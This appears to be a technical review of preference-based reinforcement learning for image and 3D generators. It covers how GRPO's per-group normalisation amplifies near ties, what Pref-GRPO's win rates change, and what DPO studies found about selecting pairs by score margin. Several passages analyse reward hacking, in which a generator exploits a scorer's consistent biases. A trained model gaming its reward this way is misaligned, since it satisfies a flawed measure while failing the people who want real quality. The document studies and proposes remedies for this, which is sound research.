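Wang and colleagues suggest that HPSv2 led to hacking sooner than UnifiedReward because its scores are closer together. Closeness alone can't be the reason, because multiplying every HPSv2 score by 100 would make the differences a hundred times larger and leave every advantage unchanged. For the explanation to hold, the differences must be small compared with the scorer's errors, and the range of the scores doesn't show whether they are.

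As with DreamDPO, random errors would largely cancel over a long run, so a steady drift towards saturation needs a consistent bias. A slight preference for saturated colours hardly affects the order when one picture in a group is much better than the rest, but it decides the order when the pictures are equally good. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns that preference into a full-sized update. Amplification could therefore contribute to hacking by giving small biases the most influence in near-tied groups.

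Win rates don't remove this problem. Suppose UnifiedReward-Think slightly but consistently preferred brighter pictures, and eight pictures differed only in brightness. The brightest would win all seven of its comparisons, the next six, and so on. Pref-GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation, so the advantages would be ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. Any eight pictures get the same advantages if the comparisons rank them consistently, whether the best is far better than the worst or barely distinguishable from it.

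Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the wider spread of win rates that Wang and colleagues count as a benefit. A consistent ranking of eight pictures gives win rates with a standard deviation of 0.33, while choosing each winner at random would typically give about 0.19. The narrower spread is a sign that the preference model can't distinguish the pictures, but the division removes that sign by giving both groups equally large advantages.

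Win rates limit the influence of outliers. If one picture scores far above seven others with equal scores, ordinary GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65. With a consistent ranking, a win rate can't give it more than 1.53. This limit could slow reward hacking if the pictures that best exploit a scorer's bias tend to get extreme scores.

Wang and colleagues also tested Pref-GRPO with noisy preferences by reversing each comparison with a probability of 10 per cent. Performance fell slightly but stayed above all the score-based baselines. This is a mild test because independent reversals, on average, move every win rate a fifth of the way towards one half, and dividing by the group's standard deviation largely restores the original spacing. A bias that reversed the same kinds of comparison every time would be much harder to overcome.

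### What the control shows

Pref-GRPO changes both the form of the reward and the model that supplies it. UnifiedReward scores one picture at a time, while UnifiedReward-Think compares two pictures, reasoning about them before choosing one. The run in the fifth row of the results table changes only the form of the reward. Wang and colleagues kept the UnifiedReward scores but used them only to decide which picture won each comparison, then trained on the resulting win rates.

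The conversion raised the UniGenBench result by 0.70 points, out of Pref-GRPO's total gain of 5.84 over training on the scores. On the four measures in the table, it accounts for between an eighth and a quarter of the gain, so most of the improvement seems to come from the better judge. The 0.70 points could also be partly due to chance, since two training runs with the same settings can differ.

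Wang and colleagues report that the conversion made the darkening noticeably milder, which suggests that win rates help somewhat even with the same scorer. But the control doesn't remove illusory advantages, so it can't show that removing them is why win rates help. A picture that leads by 0.001 still gets a complete win, and the division still makes every group's advantages equally large. The improvement more likely comes from the limit on outliers.

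A more direct test would keep the UnifiedReward scores but stop dividing by each group's standard deviation. It is also unclear which standard deviation the baselines used. Wang and colleagues' formula uses the group's, but *CANDOR* (2026) reports that the code for Flow-GRPO, an early version of GRPO for image generators, uses the whole batch's. If the score-based baselines did the same, they didn't enlarge near ties as the formula implies, and their reward hacking needs another explanation.

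### Changing the divisor

If dividing by the group's standard deviation causes the problem, the simplest remedy is to skip the division. Advantages then keep the size of the score differences, but they also depend on the scorer's units, so a learning rate that suits HPSv2 could be far too high for ImageReward. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids most of this difficulty, because every prompt then has the same divisor. Another option is to keep the divisor from getting too small, either by setting a minimum for the group's standard deviation or by adding a constant to it.

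The next table shows the top picture's advantage in each of the two groups of mugs under each of these choices. The batch contains only these eight pictures, and the win-rate row assumes that the preference model picks a winner between the two middle pictures.

| Treatment of the rewards | Scores from 0.4 to 0.6 | Scores from 0.499 to 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | 1.41 | 1.41 |
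| Add 0.0001 to that divisor | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| Add 0.01 to that divisor | 1.24 | 0.09 |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| Don't divide | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Win rates, divided by their standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.34 |

Flow-GRPO's code adds 0.0001 to the divisor, which prevents division by zero. When the divisor is the group's own standard deviation, such a small constant does little to limit the update from a near tie. A useful constant must be comparable to the reward model's error, so the developer has to estimate that error, as with DreamDPO's threshold. Unlike the threshold, an added constant weakens the update gradually as the gap shrinks.

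Wang and colleagues reject remedies of this kind because shrinking the advantages amounts to lowering the learning rate. That objection holds only when all the advantages shrink equally. A shared divisor or a floor shrinks the advantages in near-tied groups relative to those in groups with clear gaps, which no change in learning rate can do.

Leaving out the division doesn't completely remove the effect of near ties, because the scorer's errors add to the spread of the scores. In the earlier example with errors of 0.005, the group with a true spread of 0.001 would get advantages about a quarter as large as those of the group with a true spread of 0.02.

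Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, therefore go further. They subtract the group mean, raise the size of the difference to a power above one while keeping its sign, and normalise across the batch:

$$\tilde A_i = \text{sign}(\Delta_i)\,|\Delta_i|^{1+\gamma}, \qquad \Delta_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G).$$

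In their example, four CLIP scores run from 0.360 to 0.390 in one group and from 0.366 to 0.369 in another. Ordinary GRPO gives both groups the same advantages. Without the division, the first group's advantages are ten times as large as the second's, and with $\gamma = 1$ they are a hundred times as large. Sun and colleagues derive the formula from a measure of change in the generator that counts large-advantage updates as smaller. They chose its power law for simplicity, so the derivation doesn't show that the power law is the best choice.

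They compared their method with DanceGRPO, another version of GRPO for image generators, using the same HPSv2.1 and CLIP rewards.

| Generator and test | Before training | DanceGRPO | Sun and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, GenEval | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| FLUX.1-dev, UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.08 | 60.64 | 62.60 |
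| FLUX.1-dev, UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.22 | 65.72 | 68.32 |

On FLUX.1-dev, the new method mostly prevented damage. It scored barely higher than the untrained generator on GenEval and lower on long prompts. Both methods also reduced the score for rendering text in short prompts from 37.64 to 28.16, so changing the advantages didn't remove every side effect of these rewards.

This is the most relevant evidence for changing the divisor when scores are learned and continuous, but the main comparison both changes the divisor and adds the power. A run with batch-wide division and no power would show how much each contributes. Both papers attribute reward hacking to amplified near ties and report improvements from their changes, even though the power gives outliers more influence within a group and win rates give them less. At least part of the improvement in one of the papers therefore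 probably has another cause.

### Counting a narrow win as half a win

A pairwise reward can keep the size of a gap if it uses probabilities instead of counting wins. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) train language models by rewarding each new answer with the estimated probability that it beats a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. They run the preference model on the two answers in both orders and average the results, so an answer identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5.

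Counting wins would give even the narrowest lead a reward of 1, whereas using the win probability gives it barely more than 0.5. Xu and colleagues argue that the probability reward responds most strongly when the two answers are closely matched, and its slope is indeed steepest there. But that slope is only one quarter, so a small difference in quality still produces a small difference in reward.

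They use PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. They report that their whole framework, which also includes a new kind of reward model, gets better results than conventional training. Pref-GRPO could use the same probabilities in its win rates, but they would help with near ties only if it also stopped dividing by each group's standard deviation.

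### Division in a group, subtraction in a pair

GRPO and DreamDPO can both make a full-sized update on a near tie. GRPO starts with a small score difference, then enlarges it by division. DreamDPO's starting gradient already ignores the size of the gap, and its subtraction cancels the samples' shared pull towards the prompt.

GRPO's advantages add up to zero, so it also subtracts the shared part of the gradient, which would make all the samples in a group more likely. On average this removes nothing, because probabilities must add up to one. A generator can't make all its possible samples more likely at once, so the average gradient of its own samples' log-likelihoods is zero. But the shared part of DreamDPO's steps is not zero on average, because it makes the scene look like the prompt.

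A different divisor can therefore fix GRPO's treatment of near ties, whereas rescaling DreamDPO's starting gradient would not bring back the missing pull.

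## Are near-tied pairs worth training on?

A developer can also leave near ties out of training. In published work, some researchers recommend training on the hardest pairs, while others remove them. They disagree partly because they are training different things and partly because they use "margin" for different quantities.

One reason to keep close pairs is that a good generator mostly produces them. If scores vary independently and normally with a standard deviation of 1, 28 per cent of pairs have a gap below 0.5. If training makes the samples more alike and the standard deviation falls to 0.25, that share rises to 84 per cent, and a fixed cut-off at 0.5 would discard most of the data. Close pairs can also isolate a single difference. Comparing two mugs that match except for the steam shows how steam affects people's preferences, but comparing a mug with a teapot would not. *HPS* (2025)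 also gives a theoretical argument for training against the highest-scoring rejected response, since a preferred response that beats it by a wide margin beats the others by at least as much.

The objection is that the labels are close to coin flips.

### What a close pair teaches a preference model

Human labels that are nearly coin flips can be valuable for training a preference model. Let $d$ be the true score difference between two samples and $p = \sigma(d)$ the chance that a person prefers the better one. The derivative of the label's log-probability with respect to $d$ is $1-p$ if the person picks the better sample and $-p$ otherwise. The variance of this derivative is $p(1-p)$, which is the label's *Fisher information* about $d$.

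| Score difference | Chance of preferring the better sample | Information per label | Labels that match one label on a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 5.5 |

Nearly everyone prefers a full mug to an empty one, so one more person who agrees tells us little more. When two options are tied, people split evenly between them, and this doesn't distort the fit because the Bradley-Terry model predicts it. But *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors beyond ordinary disagreement shrink the learned weights towards zero.

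However, $p(1-p)$ measures information about one pair's score difference, while a preference model must learn weights that apply to new pairs. Suppose the score is $w$ times the amount of steam, and two mugs differ by $x$ in steam. The information about $w$ is then $x^2 p(1-p)$. If the mugs have equal steam, they tie exactly and the comparison gives no information about $w$. The information is greatest when the scores differ by about 2.4, where 92 per cent of people prefer the same mug.

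Ties are most useful to a preference model when the two samples look different but their differences offset each other. If a steaming mug with a crooked handle ties with a steamless mug with a straight handle, the tie shows how people weigh steam against a straight handle.

### What it teaches a generator

A near-tied pair gives the generator no new information about human preferences, because a fixed preference model computes the label from what it has already learned. The label may reflect a slight preference that people really have, or an error by the model.

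Even with new human labels, a generator benefits from a different mix of pairs. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) studies which pairs to send to annotators while a language model is training. In the theoretical version of the method, at least half the pairs combine a sample from a copy of the generator tilted towards high implicit rewards with one from a copy tilted towards low implicit rewards. The remaining pairs come from the generator itself.

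Their formulas imply that this procedure multiplies a pair's frequency under ordinary sampling by a factor proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, with $p$ computed from the generator's implicit margin. A pair with an implicit margin of 2 gets 2.4 times the boost of a tie, which exactly cancels the tie's advantage in the table above. The procedure favours wide margins because DPO's average gradient depends on a difference between probabilities, which flattens out as margins widen, whereas the reward the generator should maximise doesn't. In tests of iterative DPO, the practical version cut labelling and computing costs by over 40 per cent, though the labels came from a reward model rather than human annotators.

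In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict between ranking and generating. They trained language models on UltraFeedback, either representing every pair equally or including more pairs with wide score gaps. Equal representation gave better accuracy on held-out pairs, largely because the model ranked more weak preferences correctly. But they report that gaining accuracy on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones can make the generated answers worse, and they recommend including more wide-gap pairs when generation matters most.

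### Studies that select pairs by margin

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested most systematically how the score gap within a pair affects training. The researchers drew 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and picked seven: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those at the mean and at one and two standard deviations either side of it. These seven responses form 21 kinds of pair. For each of four starting models, the researchers trained a separate model with DPO on each kind.

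Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 48.18 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, after a correction for response length, when it was trained on pairs with the win sample two standard deviations above the mean and the lose sample two below. With the same win sample but a lose sample one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.63 per cent. The smaller gap may not explain the whole drop, because the second lose sample was itself better than average, so training pushed the model away from a good answer.

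None of the 21 kinds of pair made a model worse. Deng and colleagues measured the same starting model at 22.92 per cent. If the two evaluations are comparable, the close pairs still produced nearly half of the gain.

Developers often pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest, but these widest-gap pairs did about 3 points worse than the best pair type on this model. Their results also declined as the number of responses rose from 5 to 200. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, since these pairs had the lowest training loss. A reward model's errors are likely to be largest at extreme scores, which could also worsen results.

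Deng and colleagues directly compared the two meanings of margin, the reward model's score gap and the implicit margin. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs at a time and had GPT-4 judge the results. The dataset's labels determined the winner in each pair, so their score gap, unlike the score gap elsewhere, could be negative when the reward model disagreed with the label. They computed implicit margins from a small model first trained on 2,000 random pairs.

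| Pairs used | Summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest score gap | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Score gap near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Largest implicit margin | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on pairs with a score gap or implicit margin near zero gave worse results than training on random pairs on all three datasets. For the score gap, the difference on summaries could be chance, with 400 test prompts, but the differences on the other two datasets are too large for that. Large margins did not always help. Pairs with the largest score gaps did slightly worse than random pairs on dialogue, and those with the largest implicit margins did much worse on summaries. The two measures correlate only weakly, so Deng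 and colleagues combine them and favour pairs on which both are large.

Comparing groups of equal size shows which pairs are most useful when only a limited number can be used, but not whether adding near ties to better pairs does harm. A second experiment comes closer to testing that. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on its own responses, the full dataset gave a length-corrected win rate of 32.3 per cent, a random tenth gave 31.5, and the tenth with the best combined margins gave 36.4. The full dataset includes that best tenth, so the other nine-tenths seem to have diluted or counteracted its effect.

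The same experiment included pairs that were close in a third sense, where the prompt helped to predict both responses to a similar degree. Training on them gave 35.0 per cent, almost the same as the 35.1 per cent for pairs with the largest score gaps. Two responses can be equally relevant to a prompt and still differ clearly in quality, so evidence in favour of "hard" pairs of this kind doesn't support training on near ties.

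#### Two uses of the implicit margin

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a conflict in earlier advice, which favoured large score gaps but small implicit margins. It subtracts the size of the generator's implicit margin from the score gap and keeps the pairs with the largest difference. With a score gap of 2, an implicit margin of 0.1 gives a difference of 1.9, so there is much left to learn, while a margin of 1.8 gives a difference of only 0.2. A near tie's difference can't exceed its small score gap, so this rule nearly always discards it.

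Training Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the top 40 per cent of pairs, about 24,000, raised their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 and 6.2 points, respectively, over training on a random 40 per cent. Selecting by either margin alone also beat random selection, but by less.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, seem to give the opposite advice about implicit margins. They train models with DPO on half the data and measure the loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, on each pair in the other half. They discard the pairs with the highest loss, which have the smallest or most negative implicit margins. Dropping the highest-loss half of an UltraFeedback dataset raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate from 15.1 to 27.1 per cent and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2 to 24.9. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because they chose the cut-off using the same benchmark's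 prompts, though with a different judge.

The two studies compute the margin from different models. Huang and colleagues use the generator before preference training. DPO's log-ratios are all zero at that point, so they use SimPO's average log-likelihood instead. A small margin then means the generator hasn't yet learned to separate the pair. Gao and colleagues use models that have already learned from thousands of other preferences, so a small margin means those preferences didn't help predict this one.

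Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity. When they reversed the labels on the hardest 40 per cent of pairs, performance still fell, and they conclude that wrong labels aren't the main cause. But this test can only detect labels that are consistently wrong, because reversing labels that are close to random leaves them close to random. Their results with different model sizes are better evidence for capacity. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81 per cent for one with 14 billion, whereas random labels should be equally useless to both.

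| Study | Meaning of "margin" | Pairs that worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Score gap, in standard deviations for each prompt | Wide gaps, but not the widest |
| Deng and colleagues | Score gap and implicit margin, separately and combined | Both large |
| Huang and colleagues | Score gap minus implicit margin | Wide score gap, small implicit margin before training |
| Gao and colleagues | Implicit margin after training on other pairs | Large implicit margin |

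None of these studies found that a small score gap makes a pair more useful for training a generator. They all use language models and a fixed set of pairs for each round of training, so their results are weaker evidence about a 3D scene whose pairs change at every update. Chang and colleagues keep every pair and give close ones less weight, so they don't have to choose a cut-off for dropping pairs.

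### Discarding pairs during denoising

Diffusion models are a natural source of close pairs. Step-by-step Preference Optimization (SPO), also known as Step-aware Preference Optimization, samples several versions of the next denoising step from the same partly denoised picture. A preference model adapted to noisy pictures picks the best and worst versions, and a DPO loss trains the generator on that pair. In *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) value these pairs because the two versions share a layout, so the comparison depends on fine detail.

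SPO raised SDXL's average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.36, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 6.02. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that SPO does little to make images match the prompt better, which is to be expected if the pairs rarely differ in content.

SPO has a cut-off on the timestep, which skips the noisiest part of the process, but no threshold on the score gap. On SDXL, though, Liang and colleagues found that two versions of a single step were too similar and gave ambiguous preferences, so they ran several denoising steps before comparing the results. This makes the samples differ more instead of discarding the close ones.

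Latent Preference Optimization (LPO) discards close pairs. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method, which samples four versions of each step and scores them with a reward model built from a diffusion model. A softmax turns the highest and lowest scores into probabilities, and LPO uses the pair only if those probabilities differ by more than a threshold.

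If the softmax covers only those two scores, the probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$, and their difference is $2p-1$. A threshold of 0.5 then requires a predicted preference of at least 75 per cent. DreamDPO's threshold of 0.001 corresponds to about 52.5 per cent under the scaling assumed earlier, so LPO is far stricter. The next table gives LPO's results on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In rows with a range, the threshold rises with the amount of randomness in the denoising step.

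| Threshold | Predicted preference required | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 46.75 | 21.22 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 48.32 | 21.32 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 48.39 | 21.57 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 47.97 | 21.35 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | 65–72.5% | 49.43 | 21.58 | 0.64 |
| 0.35 to 0.5 | 67.5–75% | 48.39 | 21.69 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 to 0.55 | 70–77.5% | 48.77 | 21.48 | 0.48 |

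The default threshold is 0.35 to 0.5 for this generator and 0.45 to 0.6 for SDXL. Among the fixed thresholds, 0.5 did best on all three measures, which is consistent with a trade-off in which a higher threshold gives cleaner labels but leaves fewer pairs. But ImageReward falls, rises and falls again as the threshold increases, so some of these differences are probably chance. The untrained generator scored 0.01 on ImageReward, and even the worst setting achieved over 70 per cent of the best setting's gain. The comparison has no run with a threshold of zero, so it doesn't show how much discarding close pairs helps.

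Taking the best and worst of four samples also reduces the number of near ties. If scores are independent and normal, the expected gap rises from 1.13 standard deviations with two samples to 2.06 with four. DreamDPO could do the same by drawing four noises instead of two. If its scores had a standard deviation of 0.002, the share of pairs below its threshold would fall from 28 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, but each update would need two more runs of the diffusion model and the scorer. The decline that Xiao and colleagues saw with 200 responses is a reason not to draw too many samples.

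### Choosing a threshold

Zhou and colleagues chose DreamDPO's threshold by looking at pictures from a few toy runs. A developer could instead measure how much the scores fluctuate by scoring the same pair several times under changes that shouldn't affect quality, such as fresh noise or a slightly different crop, and then set the threshold at one or two standard deviations of the resulting gaps. This gives a lower limit for the threshold, because repeated scoring can't reveal errors that recur every time.

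One can also record the gaps during a short run and set the threshold at a quantile, such as the value that 30 per cent of gaps fall below. A quantile adapts to any scorer's units, which would have avoided the problem of moving a threshold from HPSv2 to version 2.1, but it discards 30 per cent of pairs however well the scorer ranks them. LPO's variable threshold is partly a compromise of this kind, because it allows weaker preferences at steps where the samples differ less.

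Checking the preference model's calibration against human labels measures its reliability directly. In a hypothetical example, a developer saves 2,000 pairs from a DreamDPO run, asks one person to judge each pair, and sorts the pairs into five equal groups by score gap.

| HPSv2 score gap | People who agreed with the ranking | Agreement | Smoothed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 204 of 400 | 51% | 51% |
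| 0.001 to 0.002 | 220 of 400 | 55% | 54% |
| 0.002 to 0.004 | 212 of 400 | 53% | 54% |
| 0.004 to 0.008 | 248 of 400 | 62% | 62% |
| Above 0.008 | 300 of 400 | 75% | 75% |

Agreement should rise with the gap, but it dips in the third group. *Isotonic regression*, which Deng and colleagues mention for estimating such probabilities, averages neighbouring groups that are out of order. Here it gives 54 per cent for both the second and third groups. If the developer wants at least 60 per cent agreement before pushing the lose sample away, the threshold should be 0.004, four times DreamDPO's default. The push would then apply to 40 per cent of pairs.

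Each group's agreement has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so 62 per cent isn't clearly above the target. A cautious developer would collect more labels around that gap. The pairs should come from the generator being trained and cover several noise levels. As the generator improves, the developer would need to repeat the check on new pairs.
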